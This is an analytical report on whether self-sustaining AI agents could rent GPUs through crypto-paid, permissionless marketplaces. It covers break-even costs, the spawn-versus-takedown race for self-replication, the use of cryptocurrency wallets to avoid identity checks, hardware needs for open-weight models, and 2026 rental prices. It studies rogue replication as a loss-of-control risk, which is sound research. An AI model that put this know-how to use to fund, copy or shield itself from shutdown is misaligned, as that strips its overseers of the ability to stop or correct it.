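# Permissionless GPU marketplaces and cryptocurrency-paid computing as a resource for self-sustaining AI agents

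## What an AI agent must rent to keep itself running

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Large cloud companies rent GPUs to customers whose accounts they have approved. A smaller trade takes place on GPU marketplaces, which match renters with hardware owned by many separate suppliers. Some of these marketplaces, and some ordinary hosting companies, accept cryptocurrency and do little or nothing to check who the renter is. A market is permissionless if anyone who can pay may rent without a central party approving their account.

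Writers on AI risk see AI agents as possible customers for these markets. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent today normally runs on accounts that a person opened and pays for, so that person can shut it down. A self-sustaining agent would have no human sponsor and would pay for its own operation with money it earned or held. It would still need to rent someone else's computers, and an ordinary cloud provider might well refuse it.

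The main worry is loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes autonomous replication as the ability of an AI system to copy itself across computers without human help, and counts earning money and acquiring new computing among its parts. Switching off a server or closing an account would no longer stop such a system. Paying for its own computing is easier than replicating, but an agent must be able to pay for one machine before it can pay for many.

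### Two ways to run

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and a large model needs GPUs for this. The rest of an agent is a program that keeps notes, calls tools and determines when to query the model. It needs little computing power and fits on a virtual private server (VPS), a rented share of an ordinary computer.

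An agent can therefore rent only the small server and buy inference from a company that runs the model. At each step, the agent sends text to the seller's machines and receives text back, and the seller charges by the amount of text. This is cheap to start and needs no GPU rental, but the agent then depends on the seller. The seller can close the account, raise the price, retire the model or refuse certain requests, and it can usually see what the agent sends. It can still do all of this if the agent moves the small server to another country.

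How much an agent depends on a single inference provider varies with the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer and its partners can sell inference. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware, so several companies may sell access to it, and losing one of them would disrupt the agent rather than shut it down.

The agent can instead download open weights and run them on rented GPUs. No model seller can then cut it off, but it needs far more hardware. The GPU's own memory has to hold the weights and the working data, and the largest open-weight models fill several data-centre GPUs joined by fast links. This burden may ease over time, since according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), each new generation moves self-replication closer to hardware that is cheap and easy to get. Inference providers charge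 for use, while GPU suppliers usually charge for time, including hours when the agent is idle.

### Breaking even

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of what self-funding requires. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends resources to sustain itself, and acts through digital interfaces, without ongoing human participation. The paper ranks such agents' independence on four levels.

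| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools and completes long tasks on a sponsor's accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Holds money, buys services and covers its own costs | The host shuts down the machine, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3 | Starts copies on new machines and passes on its keys, policies and memory | Shutdowns that come faster than new copies |
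| 4 | Tests and adopts changes to its own code and strategy as conditions shift | No single company or authority acting alone |

An agent counts as self-sustaining from Level 2 upward. The threshold for that level is a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq I + T + S + F + W$$

$\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs over the same period are inference ($I$), outside tools and services ($T$), servers and storage ($S$), cryptocurrency transaction fees ($F$), and waste from failed attempts and retries ($W$).

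Qu and colleagues provide two figures for a rough example. One person reported an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer MiniMax put the cost of running its M2.5 model at about one dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous inference. Suppose, for illustration, that tools cost $10, a small server $5 and transaction fees $2, and that failures add a tenth to the inference bill, or $16.80. The agent would then spend $201.80 a week and lose $1.80.

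With margins that thin, small changes can determine whether the agent makes or loses money. If it could earn the same $200 in 40 hours of inference, its costs would fall to $61 and it would clear $139. If it ran its own weights around the clock on a machine that cost $10 an hour, the week's rent alone would be $1,680, more than eight times its income. The two source figures come from different systems, and the revenue figure comes from one person's LinkedIn post about one week, so they can't be used to estimate an agent's expected income.

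The retry term comes last in the formula but can greatly raise what a job must pay. If one attempt at a job costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the agent makes $1/p$ attempts on average for each success, so the job must pay at least $c/p$. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, as evidence that agents can do paid work, but they also report that a leading agent completed about 2.5% of the benchmark's projects. At that rate, an agent would need forty attempts on average for each paid job, assuming the client allowed that many. The figure dates from 2025 and today's models are considerably stronger, but the same calculation applies at any success rate.

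An agent whose expected income only equals its costs will eventually go broke if its income varies from week to week and it has no access to credit, because a random walk with no upward drift eventually exhausts any finite reserve. To survive, the agent needs a surplus on average and savings to cover bad weeks. Qu and colleagues mention reserves but leave them out of their inequality. They also argue that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything, and that a narrow line of work or intermittent operation could be enough. That is reasonable for an agent that can go dormant cheaply, but less so for one that must pay for GPUs while it waits or find them again when it restarts.

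### Outliving a shutdown

A solvent agent on one machine still stops when the machine does. Level 3 therefore has its own condition, which Qu and colleagues write as a race between two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

To keep running, an agent must start new copies faster than it loses old ones. On a marketplace, it can lose a copy because a host or the police deliberately shut it down, or because a supplier takes the computer back to play a game.

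An agent can die out even if it copies itself faster, on average, than hosts shut its copies down. If each copy starts new copies at a rate of three a month and is shut down at a rate of two a month, all independently, the standard model gives a line that begins with one copy a 2/3 probability of dying out. For a line that begins with ten copies, the probability is $(2/3)^{10}$, or under 2%. The agent is therefore most vulnerable early on, when it also has the least money.

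Assuming that copies fail independently also makes the agent look more resilient than it is. Copies that share a host, a marketplace account, a model seller or a wallet can all fail at once. Each new copy must also cover its own costs. An agent that buys inference needs one more small server for each copy. An agent that runs its own large model must find another available machine of the right size and transfer a very large file of weights to it. Its spawn rate then depends as much on how many suitable machines are available to rent as on the agent's skill.

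### Accounts, cards and wallets

Most internet commerce assumes a human customer. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an imaginary founder starting an online business. To get a domain name, he opens an account, enters a credit card and types in a code sent to his phone. The cloud provider then asks for business details and payment information again. Such a customer may also have to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, and more sensitive services may request government documents or a biometric check. A program has no passport, face or phone contract. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work at a payments start-up and have a commercial interest in removing these obstacles, but their list is accurate enough.

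Banks also require a name because governments use financial institutions to monitor, halt or freeze payments in order to fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules therefore require these institutions to identify their customers. Cloud companies check identity too. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed passing these checks to get cloud computing as one of the steps of self-replication that models could not reliably complete. A few months earlier, Grey and Segerie had also put identity checks among the remaining gaps. Both judgements are based on older models. Better models may fail less often, but a check that ties an account to a legally accountable person is meant to exclude software, however capable.

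A cryptocurrency wallet removes one of these obstacles. It is a pair of cryptographic keys, a public one that yields an address and a private one that signs payments from it. Software can generate the pair instantly without any institution's approval, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this removes the control point that banks provide, since no central authority can halt a payment or close the account. They add that a supplier of computing may not know that its customer is an agent. New standards make such sales easier. For example, x402 lets a website charge software in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

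Some control points remain, however. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers. Issuers of the major stablecoins can block an address and freeze the coins it holds, though Marino and Juels note that launderers still use stablecoins. The ledger is also public, so anyone can follow an address's payments. An address carries no name, but a single transaction with a company that knows its customer may reveal the owner's name.

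Paying in cryptocurrency also means losing the protections of a card customer. If a supplier takes the money and delivers a machine that does not work, no card company can reverse the charge. The agent's own mistakes are just as final. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in tokens and sent $450,000 worth, and another, AIxbt, that an attacker tricked into sending about $100,000. Renting adds a further risk, because if the agent keeps the private key to its funds on a rented computer, the computer's owner may be able to copy it.

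An agent with cryptocurrency can rent a GPU only if someone with a suitable GPU accepts that currency, asks no questions the agent cannot answer, and keeps the machine running. Marino and Juels treat the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources, which overlooks these conditions in the case of computing.

### Would the open markets be enough?

Some expect that self-sustaining agents would be able to find GPUs to rent, because GPUs are scattered among many owners in many countries and an agent needs only a few who will rent to it. Qu and colleagues make a version of this argument about whether cloud companies and governments could prevent self-sovereign agents by central control. They argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and jurisdictions and pay from its own wallet. They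 add that a few such agents could matter out of proportion to their number, as early computer viruses did.

The opposing view is that the open markets are too small and unreliable to matter. A model that needs eight linked server chips can't run on gaming cards, however many are listed. Few suitable machines are available, other customers want them, and an agent that rented many would stand out. Suppliers also come and go. On this view, an agent operating on its own might find somewhere to run, but it could not grow, and it would fall further behind companies with whole data centres.

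METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has treated "rogue replication" as one of two main routes to serious loss of control. It defines this as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade being shut down by them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged rogue replication very unlikely for agents developed over the next six months, a period that has now ended, if trends held. Its reasons had more to do with the agents' abilities than with the supply of machines. Agents opposed by fraud teams and law enforcement would need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations. METR thought they would probably still fail at tasks such as setting up inference that survives hardware failures, which is close to what an agent on rented GPUs would have to do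 every day. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied agents inside AI companies, found that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust, and METR expected this to change quickly.

If the agents' own shortcomings are receding, the state of the market matters more. Much of the disagreement also goes away once the kind of agent is specified. An agent that buys its inference makes little direct use of the GPU market, and its main vulnerability is its reliance on the model seller. An agent that runs a small model may need only one gaming card. The remaining dispute is about agents that would run a near-frontier model under their own control for months.

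A market's usefulness to that agent depends on four things. The first is suitable hardware, with enough GPU memory in one place and fast enough links, that is available to rent and not just listed. The second is reliability, because every interruption adds to the retry bill and the takedown rate. The third is price, measured as the full cost of a working machine for a week against what the agent can earn. The fourth is checks, meaning anything a seller, payment company or stablecoin issuer does to identify the customer or cut the customer off, at sign-up or later.

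## The hardware needed to run a frontier-scale open-weight model

As of late 2026, the strongest model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published its weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The extra training changed the values of the weights but not their number, so engineers' measurements of K3 also apply to K3.1 Pro.

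K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. In all but one of its 93 layers, K3 uses 16 of the layer's 896 experts for each token.

### From parameters to gigabytes

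The GPU memory that a model needs, $M$, is

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8} + C$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bits per parameter, and $C$ the size of the cache of working data. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, a quarter of the usual 16. At exactly 4 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB. Not counting the cache, that would fill 10 H200s with 141 GB each, 44 RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 GB each, or 59 RTX 4090s with 24 GB each.

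The real file is larger, at 1,561 GB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded and measured it. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights and so uses 4.25 bits per weight. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision, such as the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text.

The dimensions listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* account for almost exactly this size. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts total 2.72 trillion parameters, which take up 1,447 GB at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 114 GB would hold about 57 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which brings the total to roughly the advertised 2.8 trillion.

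The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In most models the cache grows with every token in every layer, but in K3 it grows in only 24 layers, and the other 69 store a fixed-size summary. Each growing layer stores 576 two-byte numbers per token, so each token takes 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes, and the full context of about a million tokens takes 29 GB. The fixed-size summaries add less than half a gigabyte.

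For a single agent, the cache is under 2% of the size of the weights. Memory for it can still run short, because a common way of splitting the model puts a full copy of the cache on every GPU. One engineer reported on Hugging Face that running K3 on 16 H200s left about 8 GB per card for the cache. That was enough for 308,608 tokens, less than a third of what the model supports.

| GPU | Memory each | Fewest that hold 1,561 GB | Reported working set-up |
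|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 49 | – |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 66 | – |

Running a model takes more GPUs than dividing its file size by the memory of one GPU would give, partly because data-centre GPUs usually come in servers of eight and partly because the software also needs memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server of eight B300s. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, slightly less than the file, so a B200 set-up needs 16. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, at a total of $64 an hour, or $10,752 a week.

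NVIDIA's *kimi k3* documentation includes a larger reference deployment with 32 H200s, and Moonshot advises 64 or more accelerators. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends this because inference becomes more efficient when more chips share very fast links. That efficiency matters to a company with thousands of customers, but an agent serving only itself could do without it and run on 8 B300s or 16 H200s.

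Each new copy of the model is also slow to start. Moving 1,561 GB takes 21 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, three and a half hours at 1 Gbit/s and about 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s. The engineer with the H200s then waited 13 minutes for the model to load. An agent that lost its machine would pay for this time again on the next one, unless it had stored the weights nearby.

### Why total size sets the memory and active size sets the speed

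To produce a token, GPUs must read every weight that the token uses out of their memory. When a model serves one request at a time, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth therefore sets an upper limit on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{total memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

For each token, K3 uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which total 48.6 billion parameters and take up 26 GB. The other 55 billion active parameters are mostly stored at 16 bits and take up about 111 GB, so the hardware must read 137 GB per token. An H200 reads 4.8 TB per second, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. Sixteen H200s could in theory read K3's active weights 560 times a second, compared with 49 times a second if every token used all the weights.

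The unused experts must still stay in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. An operator could keep them in a server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper, and copy them to the GPU as needed. But copying 26 GB of experts for each token over a 64 GB/s connection takes 0.4 seconds, which limits the model to about 2.5 tokens a second.

Real speeds fall well short of the theoretical limit. The engineer with 16 H200s measured 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, and blamed the conversion of 4-bit weights into a form the H200 can process. Coordination between the two servers probably slowed generation as well. vLLM reached 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300s, newer chips that handle the 4-bit format directly.

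The same H200 machines produced 147 tokens a second when they served 54 requests at once, almost nine times as many for the same rent. An agent that rents hardware only for itself wastes most of this capacity unless it can split its work into many parallel tasks. A company that sells inference fills the capacity with requests from many customers, so it can charge each of them much less than renting a private machine costs.

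### Links between the GPUs

No single GPU can hold K3, so its speed also depends on how the GPUs exchange results. Each layer outputs a list of 7,168 numbers for every token, about 14 KB at 16 bits per number. The table compares typical figures for four ways of sending this list.

| Link | Bandwidth each way | Time to transmit 14 KB | Delay before it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between H200s in one server | 450 GB/s | 0.03 microseconds | A few microseconds |
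| PCIe 5.0, the standard slot for a graphics card | 64 GB/s | 0.2 microseconds | A few microseconds |
| Data-centre network at 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB/s | 0.3 microseconds | Around ten microseconds |
| Home broadband with 100 Mbit/s upload | 0.0125 GB/s | 1.1 milliseconds | 10 to 100 milliseconds |

NVLink has 36,000 times the bandwidth of the home connection, but latency matters more than bandwidth when generating a single stream of tokens for one agent. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink, so even cards in the same computer communicate over PCIe.

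Engineers split a model in two main ways. Tensor parallelism cuts each layer into slices, so every GPU works on part of every layer and the GPUs then combine their results. This usually takes two exchanges per layer, or 186 per token for K3. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or server a run of whole layers, and each passes its result to the next, with one exchange at each boundary. The serving instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* include a profile that combines the two, with tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs inside a server and a two-stage pipeline between servers. This keeps the frequent exchanges on the fast links inside each server.

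Data sheets are an imperfect guide to what a group of GPUs will deliver. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that eight H100s in one server combined their results at 87% of ideal scaling with 64 MB of data and 93% with 2 GB. Their calibrated ratings of four other chips differed from ratings projected from data sheets by about 10% to 74%. The team is developing a distributed computing network that would use the new ratings, and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated figures from public data. The team also points out that suppliers in any open market have an incentive to overstate what they own.

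### Running one model across the internet

An agent might try to run a very large model by joining gaming cards scattered across many homes and small data centres. Suppose eight machines each hold an eighth of K3, and a message between any two takes 40 milliseconds. Each machine would need about 195 GB of GPU memory, which means two H200s or nine RTX 4090s.

With tensor parallelism between the machines, the 186 exchanges take at least 186 × 0.04 = 7.4 seconds per token. With a pipeline, each token makes seven hops down the chain and one back to the start, which takes 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 seconds. If computing takes another 0.06 seconds, as on the 16 H200s, the pipeline produces 2.6 tokens a second.

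K3 always reasons before it answers, and a hard task can require many thousands of tokens. Generating 10,000 tokens takes a little over an hour at 2.6 tokens a second, almost 21 hours with tensor parallelism, and 85 seconds on vLLM's GB300s.

More bandwidth would not help much. Later layers in K3 use the outputs of up to eight earlier groups of layers and the current one, so a machine near the end of the chain may receive nine lists of numbers for each token, totaling 129 KB. Sending them takes only 10 milliseconds at 100 Mbit/s, a quarter of the travel time between machines.

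Computers with one gaming card each do far worse. A single K3 layer with its experts takes about 17 GB, so a card with 24 GB or 32 GB can hold only one whole layer. The chain then needs about 92 computers, and the hops alone take 3.7 seconds per token. If each computer is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 92 are online only 40% of the time.

Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed. A small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The company Inferact trained a draft model for K3, and vLLM reports about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass on coding and 2.6 on creative writing. At those acceptance rates, the eight-machine pipeline would produce about 12 tokens a second on code and 7 on prose. Each pass would carry eight tokens' worth of data, up to 1 MB on the last hops, which takes about 80 milliseconds to send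 at 100 Mbit/s. The gain would therefore be smaller over home connections than between small data centres. The pipeline can also handle several requests at once, which raises total output but doesn't speed up any single request.

Experiments on smaller models are consistent with this arithmetic. Borzunov and colleagues (2022) built Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and a user's computer sends each token through a chain of these volunteers' machines. On three servers with one A100 data-centre GPU each, Petals ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, at about 1.7 tokens a second. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made almost no difference, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds reduced the speed to about 1.2 tokens a second. On 14 servers with smaller GPUs across Europe and North America, it ran at about 0.8 tokens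 a second, which was still several times faster than using one A100 and fetching the weights from ordinary memory.

Petals showed that strangers' computers could together run a model too large for any one of them, fast enough for a patient person to chat with. Later systems have concentrated on choosing better chains of machines. Parallax, which Gradient released in 2025, first assigns layers to volunteers' GPUs according to their memory and connections. For each request, it then picks the chain that should be quickest at that moment. Its developers reported shorter delays and higher throughput than earlier decentralised systems. Better scheduling can avoid slow or distant machines, but every token must still pass through all the layers in order, and K3 is about 16 times the size of BLOOM.

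To run K3 at a useful speed, an agent needs one or two complete servers of recent data-centre GPUs, with a fast network between them if there are two. A marketplace's total number of GPUs is therefore a poor guide to whether it can supply such servers.

### What one server or one gaming card can run

Smaller models need much less hardware. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. Discoverer's engineers found that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, needs about 640 GB at 4 bits per weight. Two newer models, Tencent's Hy4 (774 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion), are small enough to fit on such a server at 8 bits per weight.

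A single RTX 4090 can hold a model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. The model's 27 billion parameters take about 14 GB at 4.25 bits each, which leaves almost 10 GB of the card's memory for the cache. Generating each token uses all the parameters, so the card's memory bandwidth of about 1 TB per second limits the model to around 70 tokens a second.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It introduced the current version in late October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The open-model scores below come from its comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

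| Hardware | Model | Parameters | Index score | Points behind 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s or 16 H200s | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 | 12 |
| 8 H200s | Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 35 | 23 |
| 8 H200s | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 | 25 |
| 1 RTX 4090 | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | 38 |

The leading companies have released newer models since October, so the gaps are probably somewhat wider now. The bottom row may also overstate how well the gaming card does, because reducing a model's weights to 4 bits after training can make the model worse.

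How far open models trail closed ones depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports 55 points for K3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the same index. The small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, looked even better on an older version, where it was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

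The new index draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, and it contains harder tasks, where large models have more of an advantage. Both differences probably contributed to the change, and whichever mattered more, the new index seems a better guide to unfamiliar paid work. K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work. It trailed the leader most on scientific research tasks (34% against 63%) and on a set of very hard expert questions (37% against 68%).

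Of the nine tests, FrontierCode 2.0 is perhaps the closest to paid work that an agent might do. It uses private coding tasks from real projects, and an attempt succeeds only if the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46% of attempts. The best open model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 28%, so K3.1 Pro did no better on this test despite needing more hardware. If attempts were independent, the DeepSeek model would need an average of 3.6 attempts for each accepted change, and Claude Opus 5.5 would need 2.2. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, and few clients would wait for a fourth attempt.

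An agent could also fit K3 on one smaller server by storing its weights at even lower precision. Vast.ai, a GPU marketplace, announced in its *August 2026 Product Update* (2026) that it offered ready-made 1-bit and 2-bit versions alongside the original, which runs on eight B300s. At exactly 2 bits each, the weights would take up 700 GB and fit on eight H200s. Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights, and rounding them further loses information, so the index scores above do not apply to these versions.

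Small models are improving quickly. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Qwen3.5 27B at 42 on its index, and four months later its successor of the same size scored 52, although changes to the index may explain part of the rise. By late November, Qwen4 35B A3B led Artificial Analysis' *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)*, a ranking of models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. It would fit on an RTX 4090 at 4 bits. An agent that needs only a fixed level of ability should therefore be able to run on cheaper hardware each year. Running Moonshot's best open model, however, now takes much more memory, because the weights grew from 594 GB for Kimi K2.6 to 1,561 GB for K3.

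## Mainstream GPU clouds in 2026: availability, price and sign-up

The one or two servers that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs are a tiny share of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The unit measures computing performance, so a newer chip can count as several H100s, but an H200 counts as roughly one because it differs mainly in memory. Sixteen H200s would therefore have been about a millionth of the hardware in operation.

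According to Epoch AI, the estimate covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it excludes gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a similar total of more than 15 million. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace continued through 2026, the world now has the equivalent of nearly 50 million H100s.

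Little of this hardware can be rented by the hour. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists one SpaceX installation with 550,000 GPUs and outside tenants that include Google and Anthropic. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, has a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

### The shortage of early 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells GPU price data and arranges some rentals, divides the rental market by contract length in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). It reports that AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover tens of thousands of GPUs, while smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Short-term customers often get what is left. They can rent on demand, paying by the hour with no commitment, or take cheaper "spot" machines that the provider can reclaim. An agent with little money and no credit would be a short-term customer.

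Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour. Coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models added to demand. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by even more, so some operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

On-demand capacity ran out for every type of GPU, and customers who had machines held on to them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers competed to rent B200s from Amazon at a spot price of $14 an hour each. Some of the largest specialised clouds stopped renting out single servers, the quantity an agent would want.

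List prices barely reflected the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the company's blended H100 index falling from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, although on-demand H100s had run out by February. On-demand providers usually keep prices fixed for long periods, so a shortage reduces availability before it raises prices. An agent that lost its server that March might have found no replacement at the advertised rate. The contract price wasn't extreme by past standards, since one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023.

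### Prices and availability in autumn 2026

Short-term prices rose again in late summer. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing. Companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were turning to older ones.

By the end of November, some multi-year contract prices for Nvidia's most advanced server chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information. New US export controls had left extra chips on the American market, while higher financing costs and construction delays had weakened demand. SpaceX cut its hourly price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15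 per GPU to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Brokers also told the outlet that some AI developers have begun renting out servers they don't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

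Hourly rentals became only slightly cheaper. Ornn's on-demand price for a B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives it as $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis' B200 price rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same three months, and a new S&P index put the price at $8.24. The indexes differ by more than $2 for the same chip, so any single market price is only a rough guide.

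Contract prices can fall while hourly prices stay firm, because a multi-year price depends heavily on what buyers expect chips to be worth later, and an hourly price depends on how many machines are free today. By early December, an agent paying by the hour had gained little from the fall in contract prices, but it could benefit if companies with spare servers start offering them in small quantities.

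Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks public prices from 75 providers. On 5 November, providers marked 57% of RTX 4090 listings as available, compared with 30% for the H100, 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. These are shares of catalogue entries, not machines. The index counts listings with unknown stock as unconfirmed rather than available, so actual availability may have been higher.

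The table applies Sarı's median on-demand prices for November to the hardware that open-weight models need, running around the clock for a week.

| Hardware | Model it can run | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $9.32 | $12,526 |
| 16 H200s | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $4.61 | $12,392 |
| 8 H200s | Tencent Hy4 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.61 | $6,196 |
| 1 RTX 4090 | Qwen3.8 27B | $0.48 | $81 |

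An agent earning $200 a week, like the blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe, could afford the gaming card. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about 62 times the agent's income, not counting storage or a fast network between servers.

Prices also vary widely between providers. An H200 cost $2.09 an hour at Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, so 16 of them for a week would cost $5,618 at Beam's rate and $37,041 at Azure's. The listings differ in configuration, and the cheaper ones may not come in groups of 16. SemiAnalysis attributes the largest clouds' higher prices to their focus on corporate customers.

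Spot machines cost about 46% less than on-demand ones from the same provider. This can be a bargain for a small model, but with Kimi K3.1 Pro, each interruption could mean hours of transferring the weights again.

A customer who commits for longer also pays less per hour. Sarı's median reserved price for a B300 was $5.02 an hour, a little over half the on-demand price. At that rate, eight B300s would cost about $352,000 for a year. SemiAnalysis says the typical prepayment on longer contracts is 25%, which would be $88,000. The seller would be relying on the customer to pay the other $264,000 later, so it would want to know who the customer was.

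### How SemiAnalysis grades GPU clouds

Price indexes don't measure how well the machines work. SemiAnalysis tries to do this with ClusterMAX, a rating system based on its own tests and user feedback. It assesses providers on ten criteria that cover areas such as security, networking, storage, reliability and price. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 85 providers under the following grades.

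| Grade | Providers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 | Consistently excellent, and able to charge more |
| Gold | 5 | Strong, with minor gaps |
| Silver | 12 | Adequate, with noticeable gaps |
| Bronze | 19 | Meets the minimum, often with inconsistent support or weak networking |
| Underperforming | 22 | Has critical problems, such as no security attestation or no modern GPUs |
| Unavailable | 26 | SemiAnalysis could not verify the service, for example because it had sold out or not yet launched |

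Bronze is the lowest grade that SemiAnalysis recommends. It therefore recommended 37 of the 59 providers that it could assess.

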